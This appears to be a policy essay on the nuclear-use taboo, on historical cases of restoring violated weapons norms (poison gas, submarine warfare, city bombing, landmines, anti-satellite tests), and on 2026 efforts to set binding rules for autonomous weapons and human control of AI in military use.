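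The withdrawals could happen quickly partly because the weapons had lost their purpose. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended* reported that strategists had questioned the need for them since the collapse of the Warsaw Pact in late 1989. The withdrawals widened the firebreak because an American commander without nuclear shells couldn't fire one in a panic. But they came after the rivalry had eased, so they are weak evidence for what rivals will give up during a race.

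### Why has nobody used one since 1945?

Tannenwald attributes the line's survival to a taboo, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong as well as dangerous. The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers a more modest "tradition of non-use". He argues that a state would damage its reputation by using a nuclear weapon, because the effects are so horrific, and that this prospect restrains leaders unless circumstances become desperate enough. Other explanations are that leaders fear retaliation, or that nuclear weapons are of little use in the wars states actually fight.

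| Explanation | Where we should see restraint | A difficult case |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Against opponents who can retaliate, or whose allies can | The Soviet Union in Afghanistan |
| Lack of military utility | Where targets are few or other weapons work as well | Eisenhower's interest in Kaesong |
| Tradition of non-use | Where use would cost a state its reputation | Leaders who thought nuclear use was wrong in itself |
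| Taboo | Even where use would pay and nobody could retaliate | Standing plans for first use |

The records from 1953 are the best evidence for separating these explanations, because Eisenhower and Dulles were speaking privately and felt little revulsion at nuclear weapons. Eisenhower admitted in March that Korea offered few good tactical targets, but in February he had thought Kaesong was one, so a lack of targets was not the whole reason for his restraint. His main worry in these discussions was how allies and the public would react. This supports both Tannenwald and Paul, since other people's moral objections can damage a leader's reputation even if the leader doesn't share them. But the allies also feared Soviet bombs falling on their own cities, so deterrence played a part too.

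Afghanistan is better evidence that deterrence alone doesn't explain why nuclear weapons went unused. The Soviet Union fought there for nine years against guerrillas who had no nuclear weapons, and withdrew without using any. Schelling could not recall any public discussion of the possibility. But guerrillas scattered across mountains make poor nuclear targets, so the case does little to show whether the taboo or the weapons' lack of military usefulness explains the restraint.

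Paul objects that a real taboo would forbid leaders even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states plan for nuclear use and have considered it in several crises. Tannenwald replies that prohibitions grow gradually, by ruling out one use after another, and that leaders called this one a taboo from the early 1950s. The survey experiments on nuclear use support Paul's more modest view, at least for the public. But some officials did feel a taboo. Dean Rusk, secretary of state under Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that a country that used nuclear weapons would have "worn the mark of Cain".

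The two accounts differ most in what they imply would happen after a violation. A tradition that depends on precedent might end with the next nuclear attack, while a taboo could survive if other governments condemned the attack and did not respond in kind. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so this difference remains untested. Tannenwald herself thinks the nuclear taboo is more fragile than most taboos, and that it might never have developed if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

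Deterrence is probably the main reason the superpowers did not use nuclear weapons against each other. Against weaker opponents, leaders seem to have been restrained more by fear of a backlash from others than by their own consciences. Widespread revulsion at nuclear weapons was still essential, because without it leaders would have had much less backlash to fear.

### The line in 2026

Several of these supports are weaker today. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads but never covered tactical weapons, the ones closest to the firebreak, so its end does not directly remove a limit on them. According to *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), the United States, China and Russia are seeking "more usable" tactical weapons for regional wars, and by September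 the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with either rival on nuclear arms.

The US Navy has also carried a low-yield warhead, the W76-2, on its submarine missiles since about 2020. Its estimated yield is at most about half that of the Hiroshima bomb. The same type of missile carries much larger warheads, and an enemy who sees a launch can't tell which kind is coming. Even if the attacker intends a limited strike, the defender may have to decide how to respond before the warhead explodes.

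IGCC's *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* warns that a government could defend a small, precise nuclear strike by arguing that it would kill fewer people than a conventional campaign. This argument might be correct for a particular strike, but it would still do great damage to the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, because the next government would make the same argument for a slightly larger weapon.

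Russia has moved its declared threshold for nuclear use several times. The Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, and Russia dropped the promise in 1993. Its 2020 doctrine allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack that threatened the state's existence. The November 2024 version requires only that the attack pose a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus.

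Russian leaders have also made repeated nuclear threats over Ukraine since 2022. Yet Russia did not use a nuclear weapon when its army retreated from Kherson that year, or when Ukrainian troops seized part of its Kursk region in 2024. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia's restraint looks like evidence for a tradition or taboo, but Russia also had reason to fear a Western military response.

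Weapons that can carry either kind of warhead make the line harder to see. In November 2024, Russia fired its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, after warning Washington shortly beforehand. The Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads, but this one carried conventional ones. An observer could not have confirmed that until the missile landed.

### Which of these advantages does AI share?

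The line between nuclear and conventional weapons was easier to keep because any crossing would be visible, few states had nuclear weapons, and those states kept them under central control. It became easier still once armies had a way to fight without them. Some lines between uses of AI share these features much more than others.

| | Nuclear use | AI launching nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons | Access tiers for frontier models |
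|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible crossing | Yes | The launch is visible, but not who decided | Rarely | No |
| Few owners | Nine states | Nine states | No | A few developers, for now |
| Central custody | Yes | Yes | No | Only while the model stays on the developer's servers |
| Another way to do the job | Conventional forces | People decide | A person selects each target | A restricted version |

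The visibility of nuclear attacks also let everyone count the years without one, and Johnson used that count as an argument for continued restraint. No government can say how many years have passed since the last autonomous attack on a person, because analysts still disagree about whether one took place in Libya. Without an agreed record, a tradition of restraint has no basis. Governments could partly make up for this by logging how each strike was approved, but an opponent would have to trust the logs.

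Nuclear weapons spread slowly and had few owners. Tannenwald argues that the slow spread gave the taboo time to become established. Reactors and enrichment plants are slow to build, and both they and weapons tests are hard to hide. But an army can copy targeting software in minutes and install it on cheap drones, so dozens of states and armed groups may have it before they agree on a limit. The strongest frontier models are more like nuclear weapons, since only a few developers can afford to train them. But once a developer publishes a model for download, as Meta did with Llama, it can't take back the copies.

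A coded lock works for a nuclear weapon partly because a president would rarely, if ever, send the code. Armies use attack drones every day, and a drone that had to wait for a code from headquarters before every attack would be useless once the enemy jammed its radio link. Central custody therefore suits nuclear launch systems and frontier models on a developer's servers much better than it suits weapons at the front. It also protects only against people outside the chain of command, since a president who decides to use nuclear weapons already has the codes.

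The most encouraging feature is the alternative to crossing the line, because governments can deliberately improve it. NATO spent heavily on conventional forces partly to avoid having to use nuclear weapons early in a war. An army that wants people to keep selecting targets could similarly invest in jam-resistant links, fibre-optic drones and enough trained operators. Like Enthoven's months of ammunition, these would have to be in place before the war, when they are easiest to cut from a budget.

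## Have lines been restored after they were crossed?

No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but states have crossed lines against using poison gas, sinking merchant ships without warning, bombing cities, laying anti-personnel mines and blowing up satellites. In each case, whether the line was restored in law is a separate question from whether it was restored in practice. Governments restore a line in law by signing a new treaty or reaffirming an old one. It is restored in practice only when armed forces that could gain by crossing it stop doing so.

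### Poison gas up to 1945

Germany and other powers signed a declaration at The Hague in 1899 renouncing projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gases. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine into the Allied trenches. The army wanted to break a stalemate, and its defenders could argue that a cylinder was not a projectile. Britain replied with chlorine in September. By the end of the war, gas had killed roughly 90,000 people.

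Governments restored the rule in law ten years after Ypres. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, though not its manufacture or storage. Many governments joined only on condition that they could retaliate with gas, so in effect they promised not to use it first. The Protocol provided for no inspections or penalties. Italy, which had joined, used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used gas in China from 1937.

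Restraint did return between the main powers in Europe. Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States all had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, but none used it against another on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation explains much of this. In May 1942, Churchill warned that Britain would use gas against Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. Germany had nerve agents and wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too. Gas had also become less useful, since soldiers carried masks and a fast-moving army gained little from contaminating ground it was about to cross.

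In the same years, Germany murdered millions of Jews and other prisoners, many of them in gas chambers. The restraint protected only people whose governments could retaliate.

### Gas after 1945

Iraq began using gas against Iran in 1983. Iran had a much larger population, and Iraq struggled to stop its infantry attacks. Iran also could not retaliate in kind. UN investigators confirmed the gas attacks in 1984. The Reagan administration largely played them down, according to a commentary published by The American Legion (2013), and Iraq went on to use more gas. In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft gassed the town of Halabja, killing thousands of Kurdish civilians.

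Governments then did more than restore the old rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which they signed in 1993, bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that members comply. In July 2023, the OPCW confirmed the destruction of the last declared stocks, bringing the total destroyed to 72,304 tonnes (OPCW, 2023). The end of the Cold War made this easier, because the United States and Russia no longer expected to need the weapons. Destroying the weapons still changed what armies could do, much like the withdrawal of nuclear shells from Europe.

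Syria accepted the legal ban on chemical weapons years before it stopped using them. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, Bashar Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention to avoid American air strikes. The OPCW (2025) verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared. But reports of chlorine bombs began in 2014, and in 2016 a joint investigation by the OPCW and the UN held the government responsible, as Good Authority recounts.

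Assad had also hidden part of his arsenal. According to Newsday, his government declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, and the OPCW has reason to believe there were another 100. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a penalty they had never used before. More changed after rebels overthrew Assad in 2024. The new government opened sites to inspectors, who found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and Syria got its vote back in July 2026.

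The latest dispute concerns tear gas, which the Convention allows police to use but forbids as a method of warfare. In September 2024, a drone dropped a canister of the gas on Ukrainian troops. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian inquiry assisted by the OPCW attributed the attack to Russian forces. Ukraine counts about 14,000 similar incidents and says soldiers needed medical care in 3,000 of them. The OPCW's designated laboratories confirmed the gas in samples from the scene, but the OPCW has not named the attacker. Russia denies the charge and accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*.

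Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* cites Western intelligence findings that Russian forces use tear gas, which rarely kills by itself, to drive soldiers out of their trenches and then shoot them. The University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents* notes that the United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War.

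Other governments have responded, though mildly. In November 2026, 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop. That week, Russia lost an election for a seat on the OPCW's executive council with 46 votes, while Poland won one with 117, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. In 2023, Russia had received 65 votes and missed a seat by one. These responses have apparently not stopped the attacks. The British government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* accused Russian forces of still using toxic chemicals and warned that the norm was under more pressure than at any time since the Convention was signed.

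### Submarines and merchant ships

Under the old rules of naval war, a warship had to stop a merchant ship, search it and bring everyone on board to safety before sinking it. Germany abandoned these rules around Britain in February 1915. A submarine that surfaced to give warning was vulnerable to hidden guns, and it had no room for the people it was supposed to rescue.

In March 1916, a German submarine torpedoed the French ferry *Sussex*. President Wilson threatened to break off relations with Germany, which then promised to go back to the rules. In December, the head of the German naval staff calculated that submarines could force Britain to make peace within five months by sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month, before American troops could make much difference. Germany resumed unrestricted attacks on 1 February 1917, nine months after its pledge, and the United States entered the war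 in April.

Among these cases, the *Sussex* pledge is the clearest example of a government returning to a line during a war. Germany kept the pledge because of a threat from a powerful neutral country, and abandoned it when German leaders came to believe they could win before the threat took effect.

After the war, the naval powers restored the rule in law. Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 required submarines to follow the same rules as surface ships, and a protocol of 1936 preserved that article when the rest of the treaty expired. The article specified that a ship's lifeboats did not count as a place of safety unless the weather, nearby land or another ship made them safe. By 1939, nearly 50 states had accepted the rule, including Germany. But submarines were still vulnerable on the surface, so the main reason for breaking the rule remained.

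On 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the Second World War, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia*, apparently mistaking it for an armed ship. Hitler responded by forbidding attacks on passenger ships. Britain then armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio. Germany began allowing attacks on ships that were armed, used their radios or sailed without lights, and by August 1940 it allowed attacks on almost any ship near Britain. Britain had meanwhile announced that it would sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

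In 1946, the Nuremberg tribunal judged Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines. The judges did not hold him guilty for attacks on armed British merchant ships, but found that he had violated the 1936 protocol because his submarines sank neutral ships without warning in declared zones and he ordered crews not to rescue survivors. They did not base his ten-year sentence on these violations, citing the British order and a statement by the American admiral Chester Nimitz about the Pacific.

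The tribunal thus upheld the rule without punishing the man who had broken it, because his enemies had done much the same. The rule is still in force, although some navies now treat a merchant ship in an enemy convoy as a legitimate target. Submarines have had little reason to attack merchant ships since 1945, so their restraint is weak evidence of what would happen in another long war at sea.

### Bombing cities

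On 1 September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the governments at war not to bomb civilians or undefended cities, as long as their opponents also refrained. Britain, France and Germany agreed, although German aircraft were already bombing Polish towns. In western Europe, both sides mostly kept to the agreement for eight months, and British bombers dropped leaflets on German cities.

The line then eroded in steps. On 14 May 1940, German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, and the next day the British cabinet allowed raids on industry in the Ruhr. In August, German aircraft bombed London, probably by mistake. Britain raided Berlin the following night, and Germany began its sustained bombing of London in September.

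Poor accuracy made the line even harder to keep. In 1941, a British study of aerial photographs found that only about one in three of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. Bombers that inaccurate could hit a city but not a factory. In February 1942, Britain made the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, the main target of its bombing. In March 1945, an American incendiary raid on Tokyo killed perhaps 100,000 people in one night. The Nuremberg tribunal convicted nobody for bombing cities, which the Allies had done on a larger scale than Germany.

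Governments did not agree on a detailed ban until 1977, when they adopted Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It forbids attacks on civilians and any bombardment that treats separate military targets in a city as a single target. More than 170 states have joined, but the United States, Israel, India and Iran have not.

Behaviour has only partly improved. No air force has repeated a raid on the scale of Tokyo, but Russian forces destroyed much of Grozny in 1999 and 2000 and much of Mariupol in 2022. Better weapons may also explain some of the improvement, because an air force that can hit one building has less reason to destroy the whole district. Guided weapons made up about 8 percent of the bombs and missiles that US aircraft used against Iraq in 1991, and about two-thirds in 2003.

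### The states that left the mine ban

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 drew a new line by banning the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which armies had laid by the million for decades. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines.

In 2025, five European members of the Mine Ban Treaty decided to leave because they feared Russia, which never joined. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect on 27 December 2025 (Brussels Signal, 2025), Finland's on 10 January 2026 (Euromaidan Press, *Ban lifted*), and Poland's on 20 February 2026 (Sandboxx). Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

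The five countries joined the Ottawa Convention between 2003 and 2012 and began to reconsider after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026). They are now preparing to use mines if necessary. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028 (The National, *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria*, 2026). Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that his country would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours (Reuters, *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit*, 2026). But Human Rights Watch does not list any of the five among the countries that have recently used mines.

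Unlike Poland, which is free to lay mines but apparently has not done so, Ukraine is still bound by the rule it is breaking. The treaty does not let a member complete its withdrawal during an armed conflict, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty instead. Human Rights Watch considers this unlawful and reports that Ukraine has produced and used new mines, including some that drones deliver.

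Some governments have stayed in the mine ban or joined it despite danger. Norway borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty. Lebanon joined during a war, and the treaty entered into force there on 1 November 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). Lebanon and two other new members have brought the total to 162, two fewer than before the five countries left.

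Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, about 10 percent more than in 2024. The withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty can't explain the increase, because none took effect until the last days of 2025. Half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined the treaty.

### Destroying satellites

No treaty specifically bans a state from destroying its own satellite with a missile, but after an American test in 1985, no state did so for more than 20 years. China ended this informal restraint in January 2007 when it destroyed an old weather satellite at an altitude of about 860 kilometres, creating more than 3,000 pieces of trackable debris. The United States destroyed a failed spy satellite in 2008, and India tested a similar weapon in 2019. A Russian test in November 2021 created another 1,500 pieces and forced the crew of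 the International Space Station, including two Russians, to shelter in their capsules.

In April 2022, the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from the Earth, and more than 30 other states later made the same promise. That December, the UN General Assembly endorsed such a commitment by 155 votes to 9. China and Russia voted against it, and India abstained. Of the four states that had destroyed satellites since 2007, only the United States had promised to stop, and it had already shown that it could hit one. States that make the promise can still keep these weapons and use them in war.

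No state carried out another destructive test in the three years after the American promise, but this is weak evidence that restraint was restored. There were four tests in the 15 years from 2007 to 2021. If tests happened at random at that rate, there would be about a 45 percent chance of none in three years. That chance would fall below 5 percent only after about 11 years without a test, and there had already been a gap that long between 2008 and 2019. States also have a selfish reason to stop testing, since debris threatens their own satellites as much as anyone else's.

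### The five cases side by side

| Line | Who crossed it, and why | What changed afterwards | Law | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison gas | Germany in 1915, to break a stalemate; later Iraq, Syria and others | Fear of retaliation; the end of the Cold War; Assad's fall | Restored in 1925, much stronger since 1993 | Restored between the main powers in 1939–45; violations in weaker states' wars and, allegedly, in Ukraine |
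| No sinking of merchant ships without warning | Germany in 1915 and 1917; Germany, Britain and the US in the Second World War, to cut off supplies | An American threat in 1916; peace after both wars | Restored in 1930 and 1936, still in force | Restored for nine months in 1916–17, lost again by 1940, hardly tested since 1945 |
| No bombing of cities | Germany, then Britain and the US, for retaliation and to break morale | Guided weapons | Stronger since 1977, but some major powers have not joined | Partly restored |
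| No anti-personnel mines | Ukraine, during an invasion; five neighbours of Russia or its allies left legally | The threat from Russia grew | In force for 162 states | Not restored in Ukraine; the five who left have apparently not laid mines |
| No destructive anti-satellite tests | China, the US, India and Russia, mainly to develop or demonstrate the ability | Debris and new promises | Political promises only | No tests for at least three years, too few to tell |

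In the three cases from the world wars, new law came 10 years after the first large gas attack, 13 years after Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare and 37 years after the bombing of Rotterdam. Governments negotiated all three treaties in peacetime, when no army would lose a battle by accepting them. Peacetime agreement was not enough to make the submarine rule last. Submarines still could not obey it safely, and it broke down within a year of the next war's start.

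Gas looks like the best example of a line being restored, but it is also the weapon that lost the most military value. Masks protected soldiers, wind could blow the gas back, and armies found other ways to break through trenches. Italy, Japan, Iraq and Syria used it against opponents with little or no ability to respond with gas themselves, which suggests that fear of retaliation restrained countries more than conscience did. By some accounts, there was an exception in 1945, when Roosevelt refused a proposal by American planners to use gas against Japanese bunkers on Iwo Jima, even though it would have been effective and Japan could have done little in return.

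Five cases are too few to separate these causes. They are also famous, chosen because governments kept arguing about them for decades. In 1899, governments agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, and few people now remember it. A list with more forgotten rules would probably show a smaller share of recoveries.

### Do the theories of norm decay fit?

Political scientists disagree about how violations affect norms, which are shared expectations about how states ought to behave. Price (2013) argued that the 2013 gas attack in Syria was reinforcing the taboo on chemical weapons. Both sides denied responsibility, and many governments protested. In *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, Price (2019) still found no overall erosion of the taboo. He considered the nature of the violations, how other states reacted, whether beliefs matched practice, and how firmly institutions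 supported the norm.

Denials are the weakest of this evidence. A government that denies using gas probably expects others to condemn it, but a denial takes almost no effort. During the Second World War, British ministers assured Parliament that their bombers attacked military targets, while the air force was deliberately burning German cities. Institutions are better evidence of a norm's strength. The OPCW kept its inspectors and laboratories throughout the Syrian war, so it was ready to look for Assad's hidden weapons once a new government let it in.

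A norm can survive without prompt punishment, although failing to punish a violation can lead to more violations. The weak response to Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s may well have encouraged more of them, yet governments signed a much stronger ban only five years after Halabja.

Panke and Petersohn (2016) argue in *Norm challenges and norm death* that when a norm's challengers are stronger than its defenders, the norm dies if it is precise and its wider setting is changing, because states can't reinterpret it to suit the new conditions. They argue that a vague norm in a stable setting survives such a challenge, but with a narrower scope.

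The submarine rule fits the first half of this theory fairly well. Its wording left little room for a submarine that stayed underwater, and by 1942 all the main naval powers involved were ignoring it. The mine ban fits in one respect, since its members can't redefine an anti-personnel mine as something else and have to keep the rule, break it or leave. But the theory doesn't predict that the ban will die, because the members still defending it greatly outnumber those that left. The norm against gas is the main counterexample. Germany got around the precise wording about projectiles in 1915, and the strongest armies in Europe ignored the norm for three years, but it came back.

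The norm against bombing cities was vague and its setting was changing rapidly, a combination that falls between Panke and Petersohn's two outcomes. Officials could stretch "military target" from a factory to the surrounding district and then to the workers who lived there. A vague rule can stretch in this way until it forbids almost nothing. The simple, exact lines that Schelling preferred may have a different drawback, because they can break suddenly under pressure. They may still be easier to restore, since everyone remembers where they were.

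Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2013) distinguishes disputes about how a norm applies, which often make the norm clearer, from disputes about whether it should exist, which tend to weaken it. The book *International Norm Disputes* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from six cases, including torture, whaling and the slave trade.

The dispute over tear gas led to a clearer rule. The United States used it widely in Vietnam and argued that the Geneva Protocol didn't cover it. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention then expressly banned its use as a method of warfare. Russia now denies breaking that rule rather than claiming a right to use tear gas. On this theory, that denial is a reason to expect the rule to survive.

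The theory works less well during a major war. Germany disputed only how a rule applied when it defended its use of gas cylinders in 1915 and its attacks on armed merchant ships in 1939, yet in both wars the exceptions soon replaced the rule. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann allow for this when they write that constant violations will eventually destroy a norm's validity, but that leaves open how many violations a norm can withstand, and over how long.

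Percy and Sandholtz (2022) reject the idea of norm death in *Why norms rarely die*. They argue that norms usually become obsolete, change or give way to other norms, and that even a high level of violation does not prove that a norm has gone. They count the norm against unrestricted submarine warfare among those that others have wrongly pronounced dead. They are right about the law, since the Nuremberg judges applied the 1936 rule after navies had broken it for six years. But a norm that survives in law may protect nobody during the war, and the 1946 judgment came too late to help the sailors whom submarines had left in the water.

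The mine ban will test these theories again. The five states that left question whether they can accept the ban at all while Russia threatens them. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann would expect this to be more damaging than a dispute about a particular type of mine. Ukraine claims only that the treaty doesn't apply to it during this war, but it is already using mines. If it stops and destroys its stocks after the war, it will be complying again with a treaty it never legally left. Poland would have to rejoin the treaty, and by then it may have 15 million mines to destroy.

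## How could eroded lines in AI be restored?

Governments waited for peacetime to write new treaties on gas, submarine warfare and the bombing of cities. With AI, they are trying to agree on limits while armies are still adopting the technology and fighting with it. The proposals include a treaty on autonomous weapons, an American law, technical barriers in nuclear command, and agreements between rivals on handling accidents.

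### A treaty that may not bind

On 21 November 2026, the 128 members of the CCW agreed to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. A group of government experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and in 2028 is expected to recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Until then, it could be anything from a treaty to a list of recommendations.

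Some delegates objected to the verb "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) recounts that the conference that year chose similar wording, telling experts to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures over ten days of meetings. No negotiations followed. The new mandate is stronger because it names an instrument and sets a date, but the same states will have to agree on what the instrument contains.

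The experts already have a draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The December 2025 version describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This is close to the American directive's definition, so the main powers at least mean roughly the same thing by the term. According to ThePrint, the draft also called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", which is about as flexible as the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

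The group's final text, adopted early on 5 September 2026, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that can't comply. But Russia and the United States, among others, had insisted on changes. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text lost its references to design and development, ethical considerations, and every branch of international law except the law of war, along with all mention of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

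Losing traceability may do the most damage to the line. A traceable weapon leaves a record that investigators can use to reconstruct how it chose a target and who approved the attack. If a treaty doesn't require such records, a government accused of breaking it and its accuser may both lack evidence for their claims.

### Who wants binding rules

On 29 October, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, while China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

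The total had barely changed in three years. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records a vote of 164 to 5 in 2023 for a milder text, which stressed the urgency of the problem and asked for a report. But the opponents had changed. India voted against the 2023 text but not the new one. The United States voted against only the new one, so it seems to oppose negotiating rules rather than discussing the weapons.

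Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, as bdnews24 (2026) reports. They have a point, since a commander who launches a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians may already be breaking the law of war. But the law doesn't specify how much a person must understand or decide before an attack, so two governments can both claim to obey it while one has an officer approve each target and the other approves attacks across a whole district for a day.

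In early October, Washington proposed spending five years on a non-binding instrument, while the Red Cross and campaigners wanted a one-year process. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) attributes the deadlock mainly to the refusal of Russia, the United States and Israel to accept a binding result. According to Excélsior, Russia was also fighting over procedure to keep the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that Russia's objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings.

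China claims to favour a binding instrument once conditions are ripe, which Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French institute Ifri interprets as calculated ambiguity. With this position, China can vote with neither side and keep building.

Khaama Press reported that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed binding negotiations before the conference. Around 100 countries supported binding rules. The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, but its disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the weaker outcome a "significant achievement".

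A binding treaty could discourage states from crossing a line in two ways. It could define a crossing in advance, which would make it harder for an accused government to argue about definitions. It could also give states more to lose by crossing, if allies and component suppliers refused to deal with violators. Both effects are possible without inspectors, but only if someone finds out about the crossing.

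### Getting around the veto

Supporters of a treaty have three ways around the CCW's consensus rule, and the least known is in Article 8 of the convention. Any member may propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN secretary-general then asks all members for their views. If at least 65 agree, he convenes a negotiating conference open to every state, as Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains.

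There may be enough votes to open negotiations. By September, 70 members had supported doing so, five more than necessary, though some might hesitate to vote that way over American objections. A majority can only open the conference, however. Article 8 provides for adopting new protocols in the same manner as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents could attend, argue that consensus still applies, and veto a protocol at the end instead of blocking negotiations at the start.

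The other two ways avoid the convention. States could negotiate in the General Assembly, as they did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, or independently of the UN, as they did for mines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2022) recommended both options. On mines, Canada lost patience with the CCW in October 1996 and invited willing states to write a ban. Some 122 of them signed it 14 months later.

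The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and five of its members left once they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would probably have the same problem. It could still give the line one public definition, and companies in member states might stop supplying parts. But it would not directly restrain the armies most likely to use these weapons against each other.

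Washington and Moscow have shown no sign that they would accept a rule with any content. After 12 years of talks, both voted against even a call to negotiate. This weakens the case supporters of the CCW can argue, that a modest rule the two countries accept would affect more weapons than a strict one they ignore. Preparing an outside process now, to begin if the experts produce nothing in 2028, would lose little and might make the remaining CCW talks more serious.

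### Writing the American rule into law

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed writing the main requirements of Directive 3000.09 into statute through the fiscal 2027 defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes what the text would require.

The bill would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and keep ultimate responsibility for the use of force. Operators would need to be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it off and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate data and record how it selected targets. The bill would also write the existing review process into law, with criteria for testing, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate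 the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

The duty to keep records of target selection is very close to the traceability that the CCW's experts dropped. The Senate committee would therefore impose domestically much of what American diplomats helped remove from the CCW text.

A project manager now has little reason to spend time and money on records that nobody requires. Under the bill, an investigator could use the records to reconstruct a bad strike, and the manager would know this in advance. Other governments could also see more easily if the United States weakened the rule, because Congress has to change a law by public vote, whereas a secretary of defence can change a directive with a signature. They still could not see the records themselves.

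The text comes largely from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's Republican majority accepted it more easily because the bill also endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the committee approved the whole defence bill by 18 votes to 9.

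The House committee's version includes a department-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, so some form of incident reporting has support in both chambers. The stricter requirements may be harder to pass. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the House as generally friendlier to industry and the Senate as sometimes more rigid.

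The Pentagon's leadership wants more freedom to change the rules. On 19 May, Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and that he expected policy on autonomy to change more often than in the past. The hearing also covered a request to raise the budget of the department's autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. An official trying to spend that much in a year will not want a rule that only Congress can amend.

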